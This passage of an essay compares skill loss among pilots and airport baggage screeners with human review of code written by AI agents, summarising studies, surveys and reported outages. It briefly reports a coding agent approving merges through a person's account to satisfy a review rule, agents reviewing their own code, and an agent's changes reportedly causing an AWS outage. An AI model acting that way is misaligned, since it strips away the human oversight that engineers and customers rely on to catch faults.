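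The FAA's draft told airlines to provide "appropriate opportunities for pilots to exercise manual flying skills", according to AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*. AVweb also read the draft as a criticism of airlines that make their pilots rely too much on automation. Such policies are the closest thing in aviation to a mandate to code with AI, and the FAA responded by asking employers to make room for manual work without asking them to give up automation. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, summarises the advice as using automation to reduce workload where appropriate while staying proficient without it.

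Haslbeck and Hörmann proposed that airlines move long-haul crews onto short-haul routes more often, or have them fly both, so that they get more practice during their normal work. Casner and colleagues suggested more frequent practice of navigation and diagnosis, perhaps on computer-based simulators. They also considered training pilots to monitor automation more actively, but weren't sure that people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

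### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners look for things that almost never appear, and people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, reports that airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it; if not, staff examine the real bag further. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a message also appears when a screener misses a planted image.

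The method gives screeners practice and feedback during ordinary work. It also measures their catch rate directly, because the airport knows how many weapons it planted. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

Buser and colleagues checked how good the measure is, using almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked whether the scores were reliable, meaning how much of the difference between screeners' scores reflected real differences in ability. One screener may happen to get easier images than another, and it takes many images for this luck to even out. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

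*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

This formula fitted the airport's data well. It took about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which researchers consider enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images, depending on the half-year.

The researchers then compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. A planted-image score one standard deviation higher went with a rise in the chance of finding the item from 79% to about 85%. Screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean they would find 90% of real weapons. In earlier research at another airport,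 screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic.

It is less clear whether planted images make screeners better. The average score at this airport rose to above 90% over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled through training and experience, or they may have learned to recognise the images. The airport drew on two collections of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of them a year, while the average screener saw 345 images every six months, so repeats must have been common. All the screeners saw planted images, so there was no comparison group. In an early test plan for the FAA, Maguire and Dunn had asked whether the method improves and maintains the detection of bombs, but the data from this airport can't show whether it does.

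Planted images can also teach screeners to conclude wrongly that a bag is safe when the system reports that no image was planted. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend continuing with covert tests, which remind staff that a real threat is possible and test manual searches. Screeners at this airport changed position about every 20 minutes, so they did not watch the X-ray screen for hours at a time.

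### How these jobs compare with code review

| | Colonoscopy | Airline flying | Baggage screening | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the job needs the human skill | When AI is off or misses a growth | Rarely, but sometimes at once | For every bag | For every change a person has to judge |
| When errors show | Often years later | Often within seconds or minutes | At once for planted images, perhaps never for real items | Within minutes, after years or never |
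| How employers can test the skill | By counting growths found, without knowing how many there were | In simulators | With planted images and covert tests | By planting faults |
| Who pays for practice | Hospitals, and patients if unaided doctors miss more | Airlines | Airports, during normal work | The employer |

A pilot may go years without navigating by hand, but a reviewer reads code every day, so her ability to read it is unlikely to fade as the pilots' navigation did. Engineers are more likely to lose the skills they use less once an agent writes and repairs the code, such as tracing a fault to its cause. An engineer repairing agent-written code during an outage is in much the same position as a pilot whose instruments disagree. In day-to-day review, she is more like a baggage screener, whose main problem is staying alert.

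Code reviewers get slower feedback than pilots. A pilot who flies too slowly gets a stall warning, but a reviewer who approves code that issues a refund twice may never hear about it, and so lacks the feedback Bainbridge stressed. A doctor who misses an adenoma has the same problem. Airport screeners learn within seconds whether they caught a planted image, which is a strong reason to consider planting faults in code for reviewers to find.

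A software firm could measure catch rates as airports do, by planting faults, but it would get far fewer results per person. If it planted faults in 2.9% of changes, the airport's rate, an engineer who reviews 500 changes a year would see about 15 of them. If those faults varied in difficulty as much as the X-ray images did, a score based on 15 of them would have a reliability of about 0.26, which is far too low for judging individual engineers. The firm could still pool the results of 50 engineers to see whether its reviewers as a group were getting worse.

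The largest difference is who has to pay. Recency limits and compulsory checks apply to an airline's competitors too, so it gains no advantage by letting its pilots fall below the required standard. This partly solves Becker's problem of who pays for general skills. The FAA's guidance on manual flying does less to solve it, because an airline can ignore the advice and save the cost. If a software firm gives its engineers time to write code by hand, no rule makes its competitors do the same.

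## What code-review records show as agents write more of the code

Even a software firm that has never planted a fault to test its reviewers has a detailed record of their reviews. For every pull request, the record lists the account that approved it, the time and any comments. These details show what reviewers did but don't measure their ability. An engineer who approves a change without comment may have studied it for an hour and found nothing wrong, or she may never have opened it. If the change later refunds customers twice, the record can't show whether she lacked the skill to see the fault, didn't know the code or was in a hurry.

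Code-review records can't establish that engineers' skills have atrophied. They are much better evidence about time and attention, because they show how many changes people reviewed, how often they left comments and how long the changes waited. Even so, an approval in a person's name may not be that person's decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that at one fintech startup, 27% of the merges that satisfied a strict review rule relied only on an approval that a coding agent had given through a person's account.

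### A company told to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, during which they opened 196,212 pull requests. It is the fullest study so far of how an AI mandate affects code review.

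The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, AI was writing about 90% of the company's new pull requests.

To find out how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after she first used an AI tool. Developers started in different months, and 113 of the 564 in the main analysis never started according to the usage logs, so the researchers could compare someone who had just started with colleagues in the same month whose use of AI had not changed. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after she starts using AI (a 30% increase), while those colleagues go from 20 to 22 (10%), the estimated effect of her AI use is a factor of 1.3 / 1.1, or about 1.18.

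This comparison works only if, without AI, a developer's output would have changed as her colleagues' did. The records support that assumption, because developers' output was not rising relative to their colleagues' before they started using AI. But nobody assigned the tools at random. If a developer started using AI and decided to work harder in the same month, the comparison would overstate AI's effect.

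By this method, AI use raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Starting to use AI brought a gain of only about 12%, and the rest came as developers used it more. The remaining growth, from 1.5 to 2.09 times, occurred among users and non-users alike in early 2026. It may also be due to AI, for instance if better automated review helped everyone, or it may have other causes. Estimates of the average gain after adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, partly because few non-users were left to compare with by 2026.

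Announcing the mandate made little difference by itself. Output rose by about 10% at that date in one version of the analysis and not at all in another. The mandate may still have mattered by getting people to start using AI or use it more, but this method counts that as an effect of AI rather than of the mandate.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, so engineers were not meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. It is harder to rule out that the code was padded, since AI tools may use more lines than a person would to do the same job. The study did not measure what the added code achieved.

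These results come from a company with no cap on its AI budget and many new codebases. The gain was about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. An established firm with old systems might see less extra output, and so less extra code to review.

### How the company kept up with reviews

Pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold because it had more developers and they were more productive. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the pull requests were larger.

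He and colleagues call a review substantive if a person wrote at least one comment, and call an approval without any comment silent.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of substantive human reviews at the company rose by two-thirds. For every 100 pull requests it had before, 39 received a substantive review. It later had 310, of which 65 received one. The number of reviewers grew by half, so each did about as many substantive reviews as before. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

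A shortage of time would explain why reviewers kept up the same number of commented reviews and approved the additional changes without comment. A loss of skill might also reduce comments, but it would not explain that pattern. A less worrying explanation is that an automated reviewer may have already pointed out the only fault in a change, leaving a human reviewer who finds the same fault with nothing to add. The fall in substantive review may therefore overstate how much human attention the average change lost.

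In a study by He and colleagues, reviewers did not treat AI-written changes more leniently than other changes. The study compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. AI-written pull requests were just as likely to receive a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. This agrees with Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews grew longer and comments more frequent in firms that adopted agents. Studies differ on whether AI-written code also needs more rounds of review. The study by He and colleagues found no difference, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations.

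Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests that received a substantive review were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall waiting times improved in 2026, but mainly because more changes skipped substantive review. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

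These changes in review reached the whole company at about the same time, so no group of developers kept the old system for comparison. The study shows that human review thinned out while output doubled, but not how much of that thinning was unavoidable and how much came from management's choice to rely on automated reviewers.

### What flat revert rates miss

If weaker review were letting many more faults through, engineers might have to merge more reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones. Reverts per developer did grow, to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests per developer grew faster, so the share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The share among an individual developer's pull requests did not rise after she started using AI.

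This is reasonable evidence that quality did not collapse, but much weaker evidence that review still worked. An engineer reverts a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. Nobody reverts a change for causing a double refund that no customer has reported. If the shop does discover the problem, an engineer will probably keep the cancellation feature and add the missing safeguard in a new pull request. Code that works but is hard to change doesn't lead to reverts, and neither does a colleague's failure to learn how the new feature works.

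He and colleagues therefore also measured bug fixes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests in the same analysis. Developers may have been using their new tools to fix old bugs, or fixing bugs that AI had just introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which without the company's issue tracker.

Code-review records offer one test of whether engineers soon have to fix their own work. After merging an AI-written change, an engineer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week than after merging another change. But she was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. People who merge AI-written code seem to be busier in general, and the 0.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. The test also misses faults that take months to appear and faults that a colleague repairs.

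Revert rates could also have stayed flat if reviewing got worse while the agents' code became more reliable. He et al. had no independent count of faults, so they could not measure either change.

### Capacity against skill

The company's figures can still show how much a loss of capacity matters compared with a loss of skill, if one supplies the numbers that the records lack. Let *v* be the share of pull requests that get a substantive review and *s* the share of faulty ones that such a review stops. If nothing else stops a faulty change, then

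share of faulty pull requests that pass = 1 − *v* × *s*.

Suppose reviewers at first stop 60% of the faulty changes they substantively review, and a loss of skill would later reduce this to 45%. Both percentages are invented.

| | Before | After, same skill | After, weaker skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 | 310 |
| Substantive reviews | 39 | 65 | 65 |
| Faulty changes stopped in such a review | 60% | 60% | 45% |
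| Share of all faulty changes that pass | 77% | 87% | 91% |

Thinner coverage alone raises the share that passes by about ten points, and the loss of skill adds three or four more. If skill had fallen but coverage had stayed at 39%, the share would have risen only to 82%. In this example, the shortage of capacity does more harm than losing a quarter of the reviewers' ability.

Better reviewers could not make up for the lost coverage either. Even if they stopped every faulty change they reviewed, 79% of all faulty changes would still pass, because 79% of changes get no substantive review. Restoring the old coverage would take 121 substantive reviews for every 310 pull requests, almost twice the 65 the company had.

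The growth in volume matters even more for the number of faults that reach customers. If one change in ten is faulty throughout, about 8 faulty changes pass review before output increases. Afterward, 27 pass if the reviewers' skill is intact and 28 if it has declined.

The example leaves out several things that could change the result, including how reviewers choose which changes to study. It assumes they choose without regard to risk, so a faulty change is no more likely than any other to get a substantive review. A sensible team would study a change to the payment system more closely than a change to the colour of a button. Suppose the 65 substantive reviews covered half of all the faulty changes. Then 70% of the faulty changes would pass if the reviewers had kept their skill, and about 78% if it had declined. Choosing changes by risk makes up for much of the lost coverage, but it also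 roughly doubles the damage from lost skill, because reviewers now see more of the faulty changes. A firm that reserves human review for its riskiest changes therefore depends more on having skilled reviewers.

The example is also too pessimistic in assuming that tests, silent approvals and automated reviewers stop no faulty changes. The share of changes with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. If automated and human reviewers catch faults independently of each other, the automated ones need to stop only about 18% of the faulty changes they examine to bring the share that passes back to its old level, or about 23% with the loss of skill. This calculation doesn't show whether they can, and a comment that the author ignores doesn't stop a fault. Even with the share back at its old level, three times as many faulty changes would pass as before if agents' code was no more reliable than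 the code it replaced.

Finally, the example treats skill and capacity as independent. A reviewer with twice as many changes in her queue may give less thought even to the reviews she comments on, so *s* could fall within weeks even though her skill hasn't changed. A firm that saw its reviewers' catch rate fall from 60% to 45% would have to test them without time pressure to learn whether they had lost skill.

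### Approvals rise as reviewers get used to agents

Even reviewers with short queues might relax because agents are usually right. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of automation complacency in public GitHub projects. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests between January and July 2025.

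The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of agents' pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last. Formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Between the halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change. The overall approval rate rose by 6.7 percentage points, which is a more cautious measure of the change than the gap between the first and last tenths.

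Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents deserved more trust. A growing backlog may have pushed reviewers towards approval. Or reviewers may have become habituated, approving changes by reflex and inspecting them less after many good experiences. Yu and colleagues favour habituation combined with a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had simply come to trust the agents for good reasons would have approved more changes but inspected them as thoroughly as before.

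That argument treats comments as a measure of inspection, but reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss. If agents make 22% fewer faults, a reviewer who reads every change with the same care and writes one comment per fault will write 22% fewer comments and approve more often. Reviewers also usually have less to say when they approve a change than when they request changes, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rise, whatever the cause.

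Reviewers' growing trust in the agents may be justified, because the companies behind the agents updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code improved over time, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if it had. They found that the typical pull request had not become smaller, so shorter changes do not explain the rise.

They also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time. If better agents were the cause, approvals should depend on the date. If habituation was the cause, they should depend on how many agent changes the person had already reviewed. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did, which is some evidence that better agents are not the whole explanation. But a reviewer gains experience as time passes, so a statistical model fitted only to one person's reviews cannot easily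 separate the two effects.

In the same projects, reviewers' approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so they had not become more lenient towards everyone. Approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers could have become complacent about agents, or the agents could have improved. People may also have started giving agents the easy jobs and keeping the hard ones, which would lower approval of human-written changes even if reviewers behaved as before.

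There are also signs of a backlog. The median time between the opening of an agent's pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the later half. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, though the records don't show how much was spent reading.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), a follow-up study, looked for habituation in 10,104 comments by the same 400 reviewers. It measured variety of vocabulary, predictability of wording, references to specific pieces of code, and suggestions or questions that an author could act on. None of these measures declined clearly with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as specific and constructive as before. This fits justified trust at least as well as it fits a general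 loss of care.

The researchers did detect a subtler change in what reviewers wrote. They used a language model to represent each comment's meaning as a list of numbers, and found that a reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than they would if the same comments were randomly reshuffled. But reviewers changed in different directions, so there was no shared trend towards emptier comments. A reviewer's comments may also change because the project has moved on to other work.

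From these numbers the researchers built a classifier that guesses whether five consecutive comments come from the later half of a person's comments. It was right 66% of the time, while always guessing "later" would have been right 55% of the time. It also wrongly labelled most of the earlier groups as late. Because the classifier was built to detect later comments rather than inattention, a manager who used such a tool to find complacent reviewers would mainly find people who had been reviewing agents' code for longer. It would also give little advance warning, since changes in approval rates tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were.

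Neither study measured how many faults reviewers missed. Planting the same kinds of fault in agents' changes at the start and end of the seven months would have distinguished justified trust from complacency, because reviewers whose trust is justified should still catch most of the faults.

### Who reviews agents' changes in public projects

In public projects, reviewers seem to have grown more lenient while more of the agents' work got reviewed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the same collection of agent-written pull requests as the habituation studies. Of 33,596 such pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, about 23% had been reviewed only by AI agents, and 16% had some human participation.

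Projects that use agents heavily may review little of anyone's work, so those figures don't necessarily show a collapse of human oversight. When Duma and colleagues compared changes within the same projects, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The 61% also includes changes that someone approved silently, because the researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed.

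The larger difference is in what people wrote. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Someone who gives such an instruction may have read the code carefully or may have seen only that the test failed. Duma and colleagues placed almost all the remaining comments in one category that includes both detailed criticism and a bare "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The number of human comments can therefore stay high even if few of them evaluate the code.

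Over the following months, people reviewed a larger share of the agents' work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full histories of 2,860 public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones. The median time to merge an agent-written change also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026.

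This is compatible with the habituation results, though Agarwal and colleagues contrast the two. A project can require a review of every agent-written change while each reviewer approves changes more readily. The periods studied also barely overlap, since the habituation data end in July 2025.

A more serious question is who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues recorded who discussed each merged change and averaged the results across projects.

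| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who opened the pull request | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

When an agent writes the code, the person who opened the pull request is usually the one who gave the agent its task. If that person counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agents' changes received an independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If that person counts as the author, the agents' share falls to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both ways of counting defensible and conclude that such data can't show whether oversight is improving.

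People who write code by hand study it before anyone reviews it, so at least one person had studied every human-written change, and at least two had studied 48% of them. The records show at least one person taking part in 65.5% of the agents' changes and at least two in only 20.8%. By that count, agents' changes received less human scrutiny, even though a similar share of each group had some human review. The true figures may be higher, because people can read code without leaving a trace. Some of the "human-written" code also probably came from AI tools that the researchers couldn't detect.

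The person who gave the agent its task has some value as a reviewer, since people in Oertel and colleagues' experiment found more planted faults in code they had generated than in code they had never seen. But if only one person has looked at a change, nobody left on the project can answer questions about it after that person leaves.

### Review in AI research projects

The most recent figures come from public projects that build AI systems, where contributors have ready access to agents and the skill to use them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collected them to support the proposal in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that auditors test whether AI researchers understand their own work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026, across 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations.

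Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests throughout. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with visible signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of regular contributors, so it may have more to do with which projects use AI openly than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

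Reviewers wrote almost four comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024. By June 2026, that rate had fallen to 1.8 for changes without visible AI use and 1.4 for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues read the decline as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

Much of the fall in comments per line comes from larger pull requests. The data imply that the average reviewed pull request without visible AI use grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, so comments per pull request fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1, or by roughly a quarter. The comment counts fit two explanations. AI-written code may include more routine material per thousand lines than handwritten code and so need fewer comments, or it may be just as likely to contain faults, in which case reviewers are giving each fault less attention than before.

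The sharpest drop is among what the researchers call fleet operators, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged pull requests grew from about 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone and did not check how much of their code AI had written. In projects that were active throughout, the review rate for these accounts stayed higher, at around 40%, so part of the drop comes from newer or less active projects.

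The whole decline in human review in these projects comes from these 42 accounts. Across all merged pull requests, the share with a human review fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without those accounts, it was about 77% in both periods.

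## What engineers and companies report: surveys, interviews and outages

Engineers can explain what review records leave out, such as why they approved a change without comment. In surveys and interviews, they report that their skills are fading, that they understand the code poorly and that they lack time, though none of these studies tested whether their skills had declined.

### How well reviewers think they understand agents' code

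LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* that only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI code-review tool and so benefits from findings that human reviewers can't keep up.

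The 26% leaves out people who were only fairly confident, and it could include an engineer who half understands both her colleagues' code and the agent's. Another answer is more informative, with 58% saying they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% saying they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. An engineer who understands only the intent of the cancellation feature knows that customers have thirty minutes to change their minds, but could miss the double refund in the details.

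Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the wider system and how much it could break. The missing context is knowledge of the codebase rather than general skill. 68% said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny, which someone has to know if a firm reserves careful review for its riskiest changes.

Respondents also reported a shortage of review capacity, which 45% called the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before the firm adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown. These answers are easier to believe than the ones about confidence, because He and colleagues found the same changes in a company's records. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analysis by the workplace-monitoring firm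 ActivTrak of 164,000 workers in many kinds of job. After workers adopted AI tools, their time in email and chat more than doubled, and their time for uninterrupted work fell by 9%.

Even so, 82% of LeadDev's respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed only 68% of pull requests. LeadDev's respondents may work at more careful firms, or they may count a quick look as a review.

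Another 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. A person may still look at the change afterwards, and 74% said that someone always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. Verifying flags catches the tool's false alarms, but not problems it overlooks, such as the double refund.

Many of these firms would struggle to notice if their reviewers got worse. According to Kerner, 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked faults that reached production, while 30% said they tracked token use.

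### Trust that depends on checking

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Of those respondents, 14,304 answered a question about how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16% |
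| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow reports that 87% of surveyed developers had some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. The 87% includes people who trust it only for low-risk tasks, so the rise doesn't show that developers have stopped checking it.

Almost half of those who answered said their trust depends on being able to verify the output easily. That is sensible if they can tell when verification is hard. But an engineer who no longer recognises the conditions that cause a double refund may find the refund code easy to verify because she doesn't see what could go wrong.

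Developers mostly use AI for work they are well equipped to check. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use AI to generate code in areas they already know, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. But 61% use it for debugging, and debugging seemed to teach Shen and Tamkin's participants the most.

The sample probably isn't typical. Waters (2026) notes in *Stack Overflow Survey* that Stack Overflow recruited respondents for the previous year's edition mainly through its own channels, which favours its most engaged users. Developers who take all their questions to an AI system have less reason to visit the site and see the survey. The company also sells programming knowledge to companies that build or use AI, so it gains when developers say that AI needs trustworthy sources.

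A smaller study, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. The researchers, most of whom work for Penta Global, a company in Dhaka, recruited participants through social media and professional networks. When asked how often they verified AI-generated code before using it, 55.5% of respondents said always and 34.3% said often.

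Answers to another question cast some doubt on that figure. When the researchers asked how people usually validated AI-generated code before it went into production, 14 respondents chose "rarely validate", but only five had said they rarely or never verified it. At least nine people therefore gave answers that are hard to reconcile, unless they check code when they first use it and not again before release. The most common method was manual review, at 78%, while 46% ran automated tests and 33% had a colleague review the code. Jahan and colleagues note that they did not measure how well these checks worked.

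Some participants said they hadn't had time to check code properly. One had pushed AI-generated code without reviewing it because of a deadline. Another had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of review, still hadn't looked at every file. Even an excellent reviewer would fall behind at that rate.

### Losing skill and gaining range

Of the 137 Bangladeshi respondents, 88 (64.2%) chose skill degradation or reduced problem-solving from a list of people-related problems they had experienced. The same number said AI had significantly helped them learn new concepts or technologies, so at least 39 people must have given both answers. Another 44 said AI had helped them learn "somewhat". Including them, at least 83 people (61%) reported both some learning and some loss of skill.

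Both answers can be true, because an engineer can learn how a new library works while getting out of practice at tracing faults. The wording also made both answers easy to give. Skill degradation was already on the list, and respondents could tick it with colleagues in mind. The options for the learning question ran from "significantly" to "never", so respondents couldn't say that AI had set their learning back.

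In the interviews, one developer told Jahan and colleagues that "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot" and admitted to sometimes pushing AI-generated code without adequate review. But 19 of the 20 developers said they built their own understanding before handing unfamiliar work to AI. A backend developer with more than ten years' experience first did the research himself and built a small trial project. Another developer had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology, and could check what the project did but not its code.

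Heavy users of AI often describe their new role as a promotion. In GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* (2025), developers who had gone furthest with AI described themselves as a "creative director of code" and said their core skill was now directing and verifying the work. GitHub sells a coding agent, and its choice of the most committed users excluded anyone who had tried working this way and given it up. Developers may also be right that they spend more time verifying, yet be no better at it.

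Anthropic has an interest in the same optimistic account, but a study of its own engineers includes the warning that "supervising Claude requires the very coding skills that may atrophy from AI overuse". Tavantzis and colleagues found this line in a practitioner's article. It describes a risk, and someone would have to test Anthropic's engineers to find out whether they have become worse supervisors.

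People are unreliable judges of such changes in themselves. Most participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment saw little or no difference in how well they understood written and generated code, and airline pilots overrated their instrument flying. People could also underrate their skills. An engineer who has to look up basic commands after six months of using an agent may feel she has forgotten how to program, yet still spot a double refund as quickly as before.

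### Complaints in public and in private

Developers whose employers required them to use AI described how it affected their abilities in 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* (May 2026). "It's making me dumber for sure," one said. But a UX designer at a midsized technology company complained mainly about the volume of code, which could be a problem even for reviewers who had lost no skill. The company was telling staff to use agents for broad changes across its codebase, and the designer said there was "no way to evaluate whether that much code is well-written or secure".

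404 Media kept its sources anonymous because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or feared retaliation, so readers can't check their accounts. Unhappy engineers have more reason than satisfied ones to contact a reporter, but fear of retaliation may keep some of them silent. The number of complaints therefore doesn't show how common the problem is.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News. The researchers found the discussions in September 2025 by searching for "ai slop", and dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully. The posts are therefore good evidence of what critics object to, but no evidence of how many engineers agree with them.

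Many objected to the time review took. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each. Some reviewers felt they were the first people to look at the code, and one asked the engineers who submitted a change what it did, and they didn't know. Another described an AI-written change that would have skipped most of the user permission checks. The reviewer noticed the problem in both cases. Engineers can only report the faults they know of, so these accounts don't show how many others got through.

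Tavantzis and colleagues also searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding". They do not report how often each complaint came up, because their collection can't show how widespread it is. One of their sources lists signs that an engineer's understanding is slipping. She can confirm that the tests pass but engages less with the logic, finds it oddly hard to debug a function from six months ago, and pastes error messages into a chat window without first guessing at the cause. The first sign could come from haste, and the second could come from poor understanding of that particular code. The third could erode general skill, since people practise diagnosis by forming a guess and testing it.

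Agarwal and colleagues searched the web for articles on how AI was changing code review and, to avoid collecting only one side, for articles arguing that it had not. An AI model labelled the arguments in 3,100 articles and forum threads from 2025 and 2026, and the researchers used those arguments to build a theory of how 26 factors affect one another.

According to the theory, overloaded reviewers can become less skilled over time. They learn less from each change and have less time to write code, which weakens the coding skill that reviewing depends on. Practitioners disagreed about how much reviewing teaches. One wrote that reviewing AI-generated pull requests "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs", while another asked how anyone could review what they did not yet know how to build.

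Another part of the theory is that reviewers may take AI-written code to be correct because it tends to be tidy and conventional. Some practitioners counter this by treating the agent as an overconfident junior colleague and reading every line. They catch more errors but take longer, so a mandate with high output targets discourages this kind of review.

Agarwal and colleagues present all of this as a theory for others to test. They caution that their sources over-represent vocal early adopters and include vendors promoting their products, and that AI may have written some of the texts. Surveys about AI can also be biased towards enthusiasts. The organisers of a 2026 survey of 7,258 developers warn, according to beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, that people who already use and care about AI are more likely to respond.

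### Amazon's outages

Outages, unlike opinions, show that something went wrong. Amazon's are the most discussed, but the press and the company disagree about AI's role in them.

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud, stopped working in one of its two regions in mainland China. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times reported that it happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The Stack says the newspaper's report relied on four Amazon employees.

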